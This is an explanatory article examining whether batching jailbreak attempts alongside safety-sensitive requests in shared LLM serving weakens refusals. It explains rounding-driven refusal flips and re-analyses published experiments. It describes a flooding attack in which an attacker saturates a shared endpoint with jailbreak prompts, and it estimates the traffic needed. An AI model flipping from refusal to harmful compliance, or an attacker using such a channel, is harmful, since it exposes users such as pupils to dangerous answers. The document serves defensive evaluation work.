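# Separating safety-sensitive and jailbreak-like requests in shared AI inference: benefits, latency costs and the evidence required

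## How requests share a model, and what separate routing would change

Shared AI services usually run unrelated customers' requests through the same copy of a language model in batches, a practice called multi-tenant inference. Composition-aware routing is a possible safeguard that would first sort the requests by safety category, so that one person's question about a medication overdose is never batched with another person's attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. The reason for separating them is a suspicion that the jailbreak attempt could make the model handle the overdose question worse. Whether that is plausible depends on what the requests in a batch share.

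### From a prompt to a batch

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the rest one at a time, with another pass through the whole model for each token. Each pass needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for all earlier tokens. The server keeps these in memory, in the key-value cache, because recomputing them at every step would be far too slow.

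Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *GAUSS*, a simulator of model serving from Microsoft, describe prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory traffic. To produce one token, a decode step reads all the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training, often many billions) along with the request's cache, while most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. Servers batch requests because advancing many in the same step lets them read the weights once for all of them.

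Bharadwaj and colleagues approximate the time of one decode step as

d(B, C) = p + q · (C/B) + r · B

where B is the number of requests in the batch, C is the total number of tokens they hold in context, and p, q and r are constants that engineers fit to a particular chip and serving program. The server pays p once per step, however many requests take part. With the average context C/B held at some value c, a step yields B tokens in p + qc + rB units of time, so output per second climbs with B and levels off towards 1/r. The constants change between ranges of batch size, which makes this a sketch of the economics and no more.

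*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured one decode step for a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with standard GPU programs. At that pace, each user receives about 50 tokens a second and the server produces about 1,650 in total.

The cache grows with the number and length of requests, and according to Bharadwaj and colleagues, the memory it takes up, rather than computing power, limits how many requests can share a chip. The open-source serving program vLLM raised this limit by storing the cache in small fixed-size blocks, much as an operating system manages memory, so less memory is wasted.

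### Why the neighbours keep changing

Early systems formed a fixed batch and waited until every request in it had finished. Answers vary widely in length, so a request for a one-word reply left its slot empty while the model finished another user's essay. To fix this, a system called Orca introduced continuous batching, which replaces finished requests with waiting ones after each step. Modern serving systems work this way, so the number of requests in the batch, their lengths and their positions can all change from one step to the next, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Many systems also cut a long prompt into chunks and run each chunk together with other requests' decode steps, so the model may process part of one customer's prompt in the same pass as another customer's half-finished answer.

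An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 passes, and the other requests in the batch may change from one pass to the next. Batch composition, meaning which requests share the batch, is a property of a single pass and depends mostly on when requests happen to arrive. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, treats batch composition and batch size as distinct threat models, since a server can give different answers at different batch sizes regardless of what the other requests contain.

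Requests in a batch share the model's weights and the large matrix multiplications that apply them. However, each request uses its own blocks of the cache, and text from other requests never enters its context. One request could therefore influence another only through the arithmetic or some other shared part of the system.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and the flooding threat

Developers train models to recognise and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past this training. Kim, Kim and colleagues observe in *Safety in Batches?* (2026) that commercial and open models now refuse requests they recognise as harmful, but remain vulnerable to newly discovered attacks.

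A safety-sensitive request is one that the model may be right to refuse or answer with care. A jailbreak-like request resembles an attempt to defeat the model's safety training. The categories overlap because most jailbreak attempts ask for something the model ought to refuse, so a routing scheme needs a rule for requests that fit both. The natural rule is to treat them as jailbreak-like.

*Cross-Request Safety Leakage Under Continuous Batching* (Banterhearts Research Lab, 2026) gives the most explicit account of the concern that separate routing would address. An attacker floods a shared endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests, with jailbreak prompts, and the scheduler batches them with other customers' requests. If their presence weakened the model's refusals, a tutoring company that relies on the model to refuse dangerous questions from pupils would see fewer of them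 refused. The attacker would need only an ordinary account and would never touch the pupils' prompts or see the answers. The threat therefore differs from prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts text into the victim's prompt, and from cache leakage, in which the attacker reads the victim's stored data.

Banterhearts Research Lab says the attack needs a few hundred calls a minute. That may be right for a small deployment. The server that Zhao and colleagues timed, with 32 slots and 19.4 milliseconds a step, would finish about 330 requests a minute if answers ran to 300 tokens, leaving prefill aside. A few hundred calls a minute would roughly fill that server but would barely affect a service with a thousand like it.

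The amount of traffic an attacker needs also depends on whether the supposed effect requires one jailbreak prompt in the victim's batch or many. Suppose jailbreak prompts make up a share f of all traffic and requests are assigned at random to batches of size B. The chance that a given request shares its batch with at least one jailbreak prompt is then 1 − (1 − f)^(B−1). With f at 1 per cent, that is about 7 per cent for a batch of 8 and 27 per cent for a batch of 32. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak prompt beside a victim therefore needs little traffic, and less as batches grow. But the expected share of jailbreaks among the victim's neighbours is f at any batch size, so an attacker who needs to fill half the batch needs about half the traffic. Sending a burst at a quiet hour, or to a region with few servers, would reduce the number of requests required. The attacker still could not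 choose the victims and, since the spoiled answers go to other people, would gain little beyond sabotage.

### One request, routed

Composition-aware routing means assigning each request to a server or batch based on the request's safety category, to control which requests run together. The simplest design reserves a separate pool of servers for each class of traffic, with all pools running the same model.

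Suppose a person asks how many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous. A small classifier reads the question and labels it safety-sensitive before the main model sees it. The label has to come first because the main model processes the request in a batch with others from the first pass. vLLM (2026) released a request router in January 2026 that includes a classifier for jailbreaks. The features in that release choose models and filter requests, but none selects which requests are batched together.

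Next, a router uses the label to pick a pool of servers. The Gateway API Inference Extension, a set of conventions for running models on Kubernetes, already includes a similar step, in which a gateway selects a pool of servers that all run the same base model. A second component then picks one server from the pool, using measures of load such as queue length and how full the cache is. A composition-aware version would add the safety label at the first step and could leave the second unchanged.

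The paracetamol question then joins the continuous batch on the chosen server, where every other request has the same label. A jailbreak attempt that arrives in the same second goes through the same steps but ends up in the other pool, where the same model answers or refuses it. This kind of routing changes only which requests are batched together and does not block any of them.

Most traffic is neither safety-sensitive nor jailbreak-like. If each class may run only with its own kind, the operator needs a third pool for these ordinary requests. Alternatively, they can fill spare slots in either pool, as long as sensitive and jailbreak-like requests never run together. This wastes less hardware and still addresses the flooding threat. An operator with a single server could also separate the two classes by alternating batches, but each class would have to wait while the other's batch runs.

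Either scheme works only as well as its classifier labels requests. If the classifier misses a jailbreak, that jailbreak joins the protected pool, alongside the requests the scheme is meant to protect. Mistaking a sensitive request for a jailbreak is worse, if jailbreaks do harm the requests processed with them. Under ordinary mixing, the sensitive request might have been processed with one jailbreak, but now it may be processed only with jailbreaks. Such mistakes are plausible because a worried parent and an attacker can use much the same words about the same drug.

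### What composition-aware routing is not

Composition-aware routing keeps the model fixed and changes which requests share a server. Two other practices sound similar. One is to send a sensitive request to a model with different weights and training to get a better or safer answer. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and when a message to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models is flagged, Anthropic by default switches it to another model. The request may still share its new server with any other requests, so better answers would not show whether sharing the original server did harm.

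The other practice called batching packs several questions into one prompt and has little in common with batching on a server. Kim and colleagues found that it weakens refusal. Because this happens inside a single request, separating requests from one another cannot help.

Whether to use separate pools depends on how much harm they would prevent and what burdens they would add. The harm prevented can be written as N · s · δ, where N is the number of safety-sensitive requests, s is the share of them that separation would spare from jailbreak-like neighbours, and δ is the increase in the chance of a wrongly compliant answer caused by those neighbours' content. If δ is zero, separation isn't worthwhile at any volume of traffic, and in the composition experiment that Kadadekar summarises, the neighbours' content made no detectable difference. Separate routing would also make every request wait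 for a classifier and require somebody to maintain a router. It would lose some of the efficiency of batching, because processing two half-full batches requires reading the model's weights twice instead of once.

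## Theory: why a neighbour's presence can matter when its content does not

In a dense model, which runs every token through all its weights, the calculation of one request's answer uses nothing from other requests, so mathematically, we should expect δ to be zero. Neighbours can still change the answer slightly, because computers round numbers and the rounding varies with the size and layout of the batch. The rounding does not depend on what the neighbours ask, so sorting requests by safety category mostly leaves this disturbance in place.

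### Each request has its own rows

To run a batch, the server stacks the tokens into a table X, with one row of numbers per token, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. The entry in row i and column k of the result is

x_i1 · W_1k + x_i2 · W_2k + … + x_iK · W_Kk

which uses row i of X and no other row. Most other operations also keep rows apart. Activation functions act on one number at a time, and normalisation rescales a token's row using only the numbers in that row. Attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier text, does combine rows, but only rows of the same request. A chain of such steps is a function of the request's own text. In exact arithmetic, the paracetamol question would get the same answer beside seven jailbreaks, seven cake recipes or nothing at all.

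Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) call each token's computation "functionally independent" in *LLM-42*, which presents a system for reproducible output. They attribute any numerical difference to how the hardware computes that token's own sums, and rule out the values in neighbouring rows as a cause.

A model's design can let one request's content affect another's output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of batch normalisation, which rescales each input by averages over the whole batch. *DiFR* (2025) points out that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, can also have this effect when those sub-networks have limited capacity.

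### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a format with three decimal digits, in which 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose digits this way, and the loss depends on the numbers being added. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

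Language models commonly run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format. Just above 1, its values are 1/128 apart, and anything in between is rounded to the nearest one.

Zhao and colleagues use a sum of four numbers to show how batch size can change the order of addition. The sum is computed by a kernel, a program that carries out one operation on the GPU, the chip that runs the model. When the batch has only one row, the kernel splits the row between two of the chip's processors to keep both busy. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel then adds the two results. When the batch has four rows, each processor has enough work without splitting any of them, so it adds the numbers in each row one at a time, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

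Suppose a is 1, and b, c and d are each 3/1024. BF16 can hold all four exactly, and its numbers just above 1 are 8/1024 apart.

| Addition | Alone: (a + b) + (c + d) | Among four rows: a + b + c + d |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1 | 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1 |
| Second | 3/1024 + 3/1024 = 6/1024 | 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1 |
| Third | 1 + 6/1024 rounds to 1 + 8/1024 | 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1 |
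| Result | 1.0078 | 1 |

The exact answer is about 1.0088. The request's own numbers are the same in both columns, and the other three rows could hold anything.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that real kernels commonly keep running totals in a 32-bit format, FP32, where both orders of this little sum would agree. But real sums have thousands of terms, and changing their order can still change the last digit of the total. When the kernel converts the totals back to 16 bits, two nearly equal totals can fall on opposite sides of a halfway point and round to values a whole BF16 step apart. The next layer then starts from slightly different numbers.

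If rounding causes the differences, computing with more digits should remove them, and it nearly does. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The answers to more than 90 per cent of the problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

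The same batch gives the same result, but a customer can't predict which requests will be in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. The usual kernels for running a language model also do not add results in the unpredictable order in which the GPU's processors finish, which was a popular explanation for the variation.

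### Batch invariance and position invariance

Zhao and colleagues define two properties that a kernel may have. Write F_n for a kernel that processes an ordered batch X = (x_1, …, x_n), where each x_i includes the request's own details, such as the length of its cache. The kernel is batch-invariant if

x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j, for all n, m, i and j.

In words, the same request gets the same output bits in any two batches, whatever their sizes, the request's place in them or the other requests. Position invariance is weaker. It holds if, for every reordering P of a batch of fixed shape,

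F_n(PX) = P · F_n(X).

The standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation are position-invariant, meaning that shuffling the batch only shuffles the outputs, but they are not batch-invariant. Attention kernels have both properties if they keep each request's cached tokens together, and neither if they split those tokens among processors to save time.

Each output row uses only its own input row. Together with position invariance, this means that a request in a batch of a given shape gets the same bits wherever it sits and whatever its neighbours contain. Position invariance alone would not stop neighbours' content from affecting the result. Batch normalisation also satisfies the second formula, since shuffling a batch leaves its averages unchanged, but those averages depend on every request in the batch.

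Batch-invariant kernels are also not quite enough, because serving software picks a kernel and its settings afresh for each batch. Two kernels may each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, state the full condition:

batch-invariant kernels + batch-invariant kernel selection ⟹ batch-invariant output

provided that each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input. Dense models meet that proviso.

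Xin and colleagues also list what kernel selection depends on. An attention kernel splits the cached tokens into a number of pieces that depends on the batch. The method for adding up results from several GPUs depends on how many bytes the batch sends. The scheduler also matters because it determines which tokens the server handles in prefill and which in decode. A request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 has its keys grouped differently from one that prefills all 150. The store of prompt openings that the server has already processed matters too, because it shortens the prefill when a new prompt begins the same way. The store compares text only for exact matches. The list includes nothing about whether a request is harmful.

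A different shape only sometimes produces different bits. In one case that Xin and colleagues measured, two settings of an attention kernel gave different results for 31 of 32 output values. In another, 18 configurations of a different kernel gave identical bits. Servers also often pad a decode batch up to a size prepared in advance. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 31 tokens run as 32. One more neighbour will therefore often leave the arithmetic unchanged, but will change it when the batch crosses some threshold.

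### From a rounding difference to a refusal

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Under greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, the server always takes the highest. Suppose the two leading candidates for the first token of an answer are one that begins a refusal, with logit z_r, and one that begins a compliant reply, with logit z_c. A change in the batch's shape shifts the two logits by ε_r and ε_c. The model's choice moves from refusing to complying if

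ε_c − ε_r > z_r − z_c.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) covers the general case, in which any other token may overtake the top-ranked one. It reports that running a model at a different precision typically shifts each logit by about 0.026, which is usually too little for the third-ranked token to matter.

In an illustration from Banterhearts Research Lab, the refusing token scores 3.21 and the compliant token 3.18 when a prompt runs alone, so the model refuses. In a batch, the scores become 3.19 and 3.20. This relative shift of 0.04 exceeds the original gap of 0.03, so the model complies. A refusal flip is a change like this between refusing and complying when the same prompt runs under a different serving condition. If the refusing token had started at 6.21, the same shift would have narrowed the gap from 3.03 to 2.99, and the model would still have refused. Flipping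 that prompt would take a shift about 76 times as large.

Measurements support the role of near ties. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small Qwen model's choices for the same sequences run alone and in a batch of 32, using FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the gap between the top two tokens had been below 0.05. Only 4.4 per cent of the steps with a gap that small changed. Running each sequence alone a second time produced no changes. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tested five sources of rounding noise in another setting and found disagreement at 53 of 5,253 positions. The top two logits were within 0.25 of each other at 94 per cent of those 53 positions, compared with 4.5 per cent of all positions.

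The size of the gap between two tokens' scores that rounding can close depends on the number format. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a BF16 model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, the two were within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other, with "have" ahead. The percentages in the first run correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so one rounding step may have been enough to close the gap.

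Most token changes don't affect whether a model refuses. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A near tie between two tokens can change whether the model refuses only if one leads to a refusal and the other doesn't. When the leading token begins a refusal, the runner-up often begins another refusal in different words.

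A neighbour's effect also depends on when it joins the batch. Prefill produces the first token, so when that token determines whether the model refuses, requests that join afterwards can't affect the outcome. Some answers begin neutrally and turn into refusals later, and these involve more near ties between candidate tokens along the way. Gond and colleagues found that answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, then diverged quickly.

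Greedy decoding also makes the effect look larger than it would be for most users. Chat services often draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and this randomness affects the outcome far more than the rounding does. With only the two candidates above, at temperature 1, the shift from 3.21 against 3.18 to 3.19 against 3.20 lowers the chance of refusal from 50.7 to 49.8 per cent. For the prompt with the wide gap, it falls from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent.

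The evidence that rounding differences cause actual refusal flips comes from one serving setup. Kadadekar reran prompts that had appeared to flip under batching, with and without batch-invariant kernels. Every flip disappeared with those kernels, as would be expected if rounding were the cause, although the test covered only three small models on one type of GPU.

### What sorting by category leaves in place

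Suppose the paracetamol question shares a batch of eight with seven jailbreaks, and these are replaced with seven recipes that have the same token counts, arrive at the same moments and finish after the same number of steps. In a dense model with ordinary kernels, the answer to the paracetamol question should be identical to the last bit. Composition-aware routing makes roughly this substitution, so it would not reduce rounding differences. Batch sizes in the protected pool would still vary with traffic, and the answers to near-tied prompts would still depend on them.

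This also changes the flooding threat. An attacker who sends a burst of traffic alters the shape of other people's batches whether the burst contains recipe requests or jailbreak attempts, and a router looking for jailbreaks would let the recipe requests through.

Safety categories can differ in prompt and reply length, and where they do, sorting by category has an indirect effect. Banterhearts Research Lab used filler requests to give each batch a chosen composition. Its jailbreak fillers averaged 85.8 tokens and its benign ones 58.5, so seven jailbreak fillers brought about 190 more tokens into the batch than seven benign ones. The lab also estimates that refusals run to 20–40 tokens and other answers to 100–200, so a neighbour that the model refuses leaves the batch sooner. Researchers who found a difference between jailbreak and benign neighbours would have to rule out length before attributing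 it to content. An operator who wanted this effect could sort by length directly, without a safety classifier.

Separate pools also change batch size. If a server with 32 running requests moves 4 sensitive ones to a separate pool, those 4 run in a batch of 4, and the software may choose different kernels for them. That would change the rounding, but there is no reason to think the new rounding is safer. Yuan and colleagues compared batches of 8, 16 and 32 and were surprised to find that token probabilities varied more in the smaller batches.

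Running a request alone also gives a rounded result, which is not necessarily more accurate than the batched one. In the four-number sum, the solo order came closer to the exact value, but with 1.5/1024 three times followed by 1, the running total comes closer. An operator who wants refusals not to depend on the batch at all has to keep the arithmetic the same across batches, using batch-invariant kernels or batches of constant shape, which makes inference slower.

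### Could rounding favour unsafe answers?

In the composition experiment, few responses flipped between solo and batched runs, but most of those that did went in the unsafe direction, from refusal to compliance, whether the neighbours were benign or jailbreaks. Rounding errors have no obvious bias towards compliance. Banterhearts Research Lab proposes an explanation based on how close prompts are to the boundary between the two decisions. Rounding errors are too small to change a confident refusal or confident compliance. Among the borderline cases, the lab suggests, safety training leaves more prompts that the model barely refuses than prompts it barely answers. Small random changes would then flip more prompts from refusal to compliance than the reverse.

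A narrow gap between the compliant and refusing tokens doesn't by itself explain why more flips go towards compliance than towards safety. The lab points out that if the compliant token starts at 3.21 and the refusing token at 3.18, a push of the same size flips the prompt towards safety. The explanation therefore requires more prompts to start just on the refusing side than just on the compliant side, but the lab infers this surplus from the same flips it is supposed to explain.

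There is a further difficulty, which seems to me­thodically prior to counting prompts.

A solo run also has rounding error. Let g be the gap that exact arithmetic would give for some prompt. A solo run gives g plus one small error, and a batched run gives g plus another. If both errors follow the same distribution, the prompt is as likely to be refused alone and answered in the batch as the reverse. This holds however many prompts sit on either side of the boundary, so a surplus of refusals close to the boundary would not make either change more common than the other.

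The conjecture requires assuming that solo runs are more accurate, so that batching adds noise and moves more prompts from the crowded side of the boundary to the emptier side than the other way. Even then, the density of prompts would have to change very sharply at the boundary to make the flips lopsided, because rounding can flip only prompts within a few hundredths of a logit of a tie. If the density doubled with every logit towards refusal, it would change by less than 3 per cent over 0.04 of a logit, and the flips would be almost even in both directions. The three models refused 66 to 80 per cent of the prompts when run alone, but this doesn't support the conjecture, because the figure describes the whole set and is weak evidence about the few prompts near a tie.

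Scoring errors could more easily produce a lean towards unsafe flips. Banterhearts Research Lab detected refusals by matching text patterns. When a token changes early in an answer, a refusal can end up worded differently and no longer match, so the scorer records it as compliance. Kadadekar reports that a reviewer read candidate flips from a related experiment and found that most were scoring artefacts of this general kind. Even if every answer were equally likely to be mislabelled, about 74 per cent of the recorded flips would look unsafe, because the models refused 1,040 of 1,404 times when run alone.

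A particular pair of kernels could also shift a particular model's logits in a consistent direction, towards compliance in one model and towards refusal in another. I know of no measurement of this, but it would be consistent with results from a larger set of models. Across the 15 models that Kadadekar pools from the experiments in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), flips towards refusal outnumbered flips towards compliance by 159 to 81. Those experiments varied batch size, which affects outputs through the same rounding. If safety training generally left a surplus of borderline refusals, more of the flips there should have been towards compliance too.

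The conjecture might still hold for the three small models that prompted it. An easy check would be to record the gap between the refusing and compliant tokens for every prompt and count how many gaps lie within 0.05 of zero on each side.

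## Experiments on whether neighbouring requests change refusals

In March 2026, Banterhearts Research Lab published the largest direct test of whether jailbreak neighbours weaken refusals. The lab ran prompts beside jailbreak requests and beside benign ones and found almost no difference. Kadadekar reported the same data again that May as one of four studies in a workshop paper. Both accounts advise against composition-aware routing. However, the lab could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1 per cent of the runs it checked.

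### What the lab did

The lab used three small open models: Llama 3.2 in versions with 1.2 and 3.2 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. It served them with vLLM on a laptop graphics card. In the main phase, each model answered 468 prompts under five conditions. It answered each prompt once alone. In the other four runs, the lab sent seven fillers with the target prompt to make a batch of eight, and put the target at a random position among them. The fillers were:

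- seven benign requests
- seven jailbreak attempts
- four benign requests and three jailbreak attempts
- seven requests that models usually refuse.

The last condition tested whether neighbouring requests that the model firmly refuses could strengthen its refusal of the target, the reverse of the flooding threat. All runs used temperature zero, so random sampling could not have caused any change.

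The main phase produced 7,020 records. Another 2,910 came from knowledge and reasoning questions, which the models answered both alone and alongside jailbreak requests. Three smaller tests brought the total to 14,250.

The lab reports a "refusal rate" over all 468 prompts, but only 220 test refusal. These are 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench set and 120 jailbreak-style prompts. Another 198 come from BBQ, which tests for stereotyped answers, and 50 come from TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The rate is therefore better read as the share of answers scored as safe.

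| Model | Alone | Benign fillers | Jailbreak fillers | Mixed fillers | Refusal-inducing fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3.2 billion | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 79.6% | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 79.0% |

No model scored higher in a batch than alone, and the largest fall was 1.06 percentage points, for the larger Llama model with jailbreak fillers. Across the three models, jailbreak fillers lowered the total score by the equivalent of 9 answers in 1,404, mostly outside the refusal tasks. The lab's rates for each task imply that TruthfulQA accounts for 4 of these, BBQ for 3, and AdvBench and the jailbreak-style prompts for 1 each. Kadadekar's appendix lists TruthfulQA as a test of capability, which would exclude it from a safety score.

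Results on the knowledge and reasoning questions hardly changed. Two models gave the same results whether the questions ran alone or beside jailbreak requests, and the third got one fewer right out of 485. These questions are multiple choice, so a small change in a model's wording is less likely to alter the score than it would be with free-text answers.

### Counting the answers that changed

The lab ran every prompt under every condition, so it could compare each prompt with itself. McNemar's test makes this comparison using only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the condition makes no difference, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose four prompts change, all from safe to unsafe. The probability that all four would change in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is above the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use for significance.

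The lab ran this test 21 times, on seven pairs of conditions in each of three models, and found no significant result. This is only weak evidence of no effect, because too few prompts changed between conditions. A comparison needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach a p-value below 0.05. In 19 of the 21 comparisons, five or fewer prompts changed, so the result could not have been significant.

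Adding the three models together gives larger counts. These are the changes between running alone and running in each kind of batch:

| Fillers | Changed to unsafe | Changed to safe | Probability if direction were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Jailbreak | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Mixed | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Refusal-inducing | 8 | 3 | 0.227 |

The lab treats this lean towards unsafe answers as a secondary finding, separate from its main finding of no overall effect, but both come from the same comparison. It tested these counts with the exact form of McNemar's test, pooling all three models. Each model alone had too few changes to show a lean, but the pooled counts had enough. In the lab's averages, the fall is 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the fillers.

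This evidence is weaker than the three small p-values suggest. The lab decided to test direction after seeing the data, and only the mixed condition remains significant after correcting for four tests. The jailbreak condition also fails a more lenient correction, Holm's method, because its p-value of 0.021 is above the required 0.0167, although the lab says it passes.

Kadadekar pools the benign, jailbreak and mixed conditions and reports that 28 of 31 flips (90 per cent) were towards unsafe, with a 95 per cent interval of 75 to 97 per cent. The interval is too narrow because the flips are not independent. All three conditions use the same prompts and are compared with the same solo run, so if a model happened to refuse a prompt only in that run, that one refusal could count as three unsafe flips.

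In the lab's comparisons between different kinds of batch, the three conditions produced 3, 1 and 2 unsafe flips in the smaller Llama model, and all six came from the same three prompts. By this reference's calculation, the 28 unsafe flips came from between 13 and 17 distinct combinations of prompt and model, and the 3 safe flips from 2. Counting each combination once still leaves a lean towards unsafe flips. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would have a probability of about 0.007. The pooled figure also leaves out the refusal-inducing condition, which had the weakest lean. Including it would make the count 36 unsafe flips out of 42.

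### Jailbreak neighbours compared with benign ones

The lean towards unsafe answers appears when prompts run in a batch instead of alone. Prompts would still run in batches under routing, so the relevant comparison is between batches with benign fillers and batches with jailbreak fillers.

Here the lean disappears. In the smaller Llama model, 2 prompts changed, both towards safe when jailbreaks replaced the benign fillers. In the larger one, 2 changed towards unsafe. In Qwen, 2 changed towards unsafe and 1 towards safe. That makes 4 unsafe and 3 safe flips in 1,404 pairs, so the net change is

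(4 − 3) / 1,404 = 0.07 percentage points

with a standard error of about √(4 + 3) / 1,404, or 0.19 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.4 points. The table gives the same calculation for the other fillers. The net changes and intervals are this reference's own, worked out from the lab's counts.

| Fillers replacing benign ones | Changed to unsafe | Changed to safe | Net change towards unsafe | 95% interval |
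|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 | 3 | +0.07 points | −0.3 to +0.4 |
| Mixed | 6 | 3 | +0.21 points | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| Refusal-inducing | 4 | 6 | −0.14 points | −0.6 to +0.3 |

If the jailbreak content of neighbouring requests changed refusals, seven jailbreaks should have a larger effect than three. The mixed batches, with three, had the larger net change, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

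The two tasks that test refusal show no net difference. The models gave safe answers to AdvBench prompts in 242 of 300 runs with benign fillers and in 242 of 300 with jailbreak fillers. For the jailbreak-style prompts, the count was 199 of 360 with either type of filler. These results show no sign that jailbreak fillers made the models refuse less, although equal totals could hide changes that cancelled out.

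The intervals are calculated as if all 1,404 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from 468 prompts that each ran on three models. If the same prompts tend to flip in several models, the intervals should be somewhat wider. This probably matters little here, because the direction of the change differed between the models.

Benign fillers also only approximate a protected pool, which would contain other safety-sensitive requests. The model would refuse some of those, so refusal-inducing fillers may be a closer match in some services. The lab doesn't report a direct comparison between refusal-inducing and jailbreak fillers. Compared with running each request alone, there were a net 8 flips towards unsafe with jailbreak fillers and a net 5 with refusal-inducing fillers, a difference of 3 in 1,404, or 0.2 percentage points.

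### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

Banterhearts Research Lab reports a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 percentage points for the main phase, meaning that the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant result if the true effect were that size. It tells operators that smaller effects are undetectable, and Kadadekar repeats the figure in the paper's abstract. A change of 4.7 points in refusals would be serious, so if the experiment really could not detect anything smaller, it would provide little evidence about routing.

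The figure comes from a formula for comparing two separate groups of prompts:

2.8 × √(2 · p · (1 − p) / n)

where p is the safe-answer rate of 0.737, n is 1,404, and 2.8 combines the usual significance threshold with the 80 per cent chance of detection. This gives 4.66 points, which rounds to the lab's figure. The formula has to allow for the possibility that one group contains harder prompts than the other. In this experiment, the prompts were the same in both.

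With paired data, only the prompts that change add noise. If d prompts change, the minimum detectable effect is roughly

2.8 × √d / n

This comes to 0.6 points for the 10 changes between running alone and running beside jailbreaks, and 0.5 points for the 7 changes between benign and jailbreak fillers. Both figures are slightly too low because a real effect would add changes of its own, and so more noise. Allowing for that raises both to a little under 1 point, still about a fifth of the reported limit.

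A paired analysis the lab had already done shows that the experiment could detect effects smaller than 4.7 points. The lab was testing whether batching and running alone were equivalent to within 3 points, and it estimated that jailbreak fillers lowered the safe-answer rate by 0.64 points, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.02. The lab calls this a 95 per cent interval, though its width matches a 90 per cent one, which is standard for this kind of test. Either way, the experiment distinguished a difference of less than a point from zero.

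### Did the requests really share a batch?

All these figures assume that each target ran in the same batch as its intended fillers. The lab sent eight requests together, but vLLM's scheduler selects which requests to process in each pass, and the lab found no way to force a particular batch. The lab confirmed that the target shared a batch with its fillers in 2,466 of 11,151 runs, or 22.1 per cent. In the rest, the target may have run alone or with only some of its fillers.

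Runs that missed their fillers would dilute any effect. If a share v of the runs had the intended neighbours and the others behaved as if the target were alone, then

measured effect = v × true effect

so the true effect is the measured one divided by v. Suppose jailbreak neighbours really lowered the rate of safe answers by 10 points. With v at 0.221, the experiment would show a fall of only 2.2 points. The table applies this correction to the lab's detection limit and to the paired figures calculated above.

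| Quantity | As measured | Divided by 0.221 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's minimum detectable effect | 4.7 points | 21 points |
| Paired minimum detectable effect, jailbreak fillers against running alone | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Jailbreak against benign fillers, net change | +0.07 points | +0.3 points |
| Jailbreak against benign fillers, 95% interval | −0.3 to +0.4 points | −1.3 to +2.0 points |

The lab warns that an effect of up to about 21 percentage points could have gone undetected among the requests that did share a batch. The paired data give a much lower limit. Even with the full correction for dilution, the upper end of the interval for jailbreak versus benign neighbours is 2 points. An effect of that size would still be too large for many services, since it would mean one extra unsafe answer per 50 sensitive requests processed beside jailbreaks.

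Banterhearts Research Lab argues in *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), a summary of six of its studies, that a finding of no effect when 22.1 per cent of requests had their intended neighbours would probably also hold at 100 per cent. This reasoning is mistaken, because an effect too small to see in a diluted experiment could become visible once every request had its intended neighbours.

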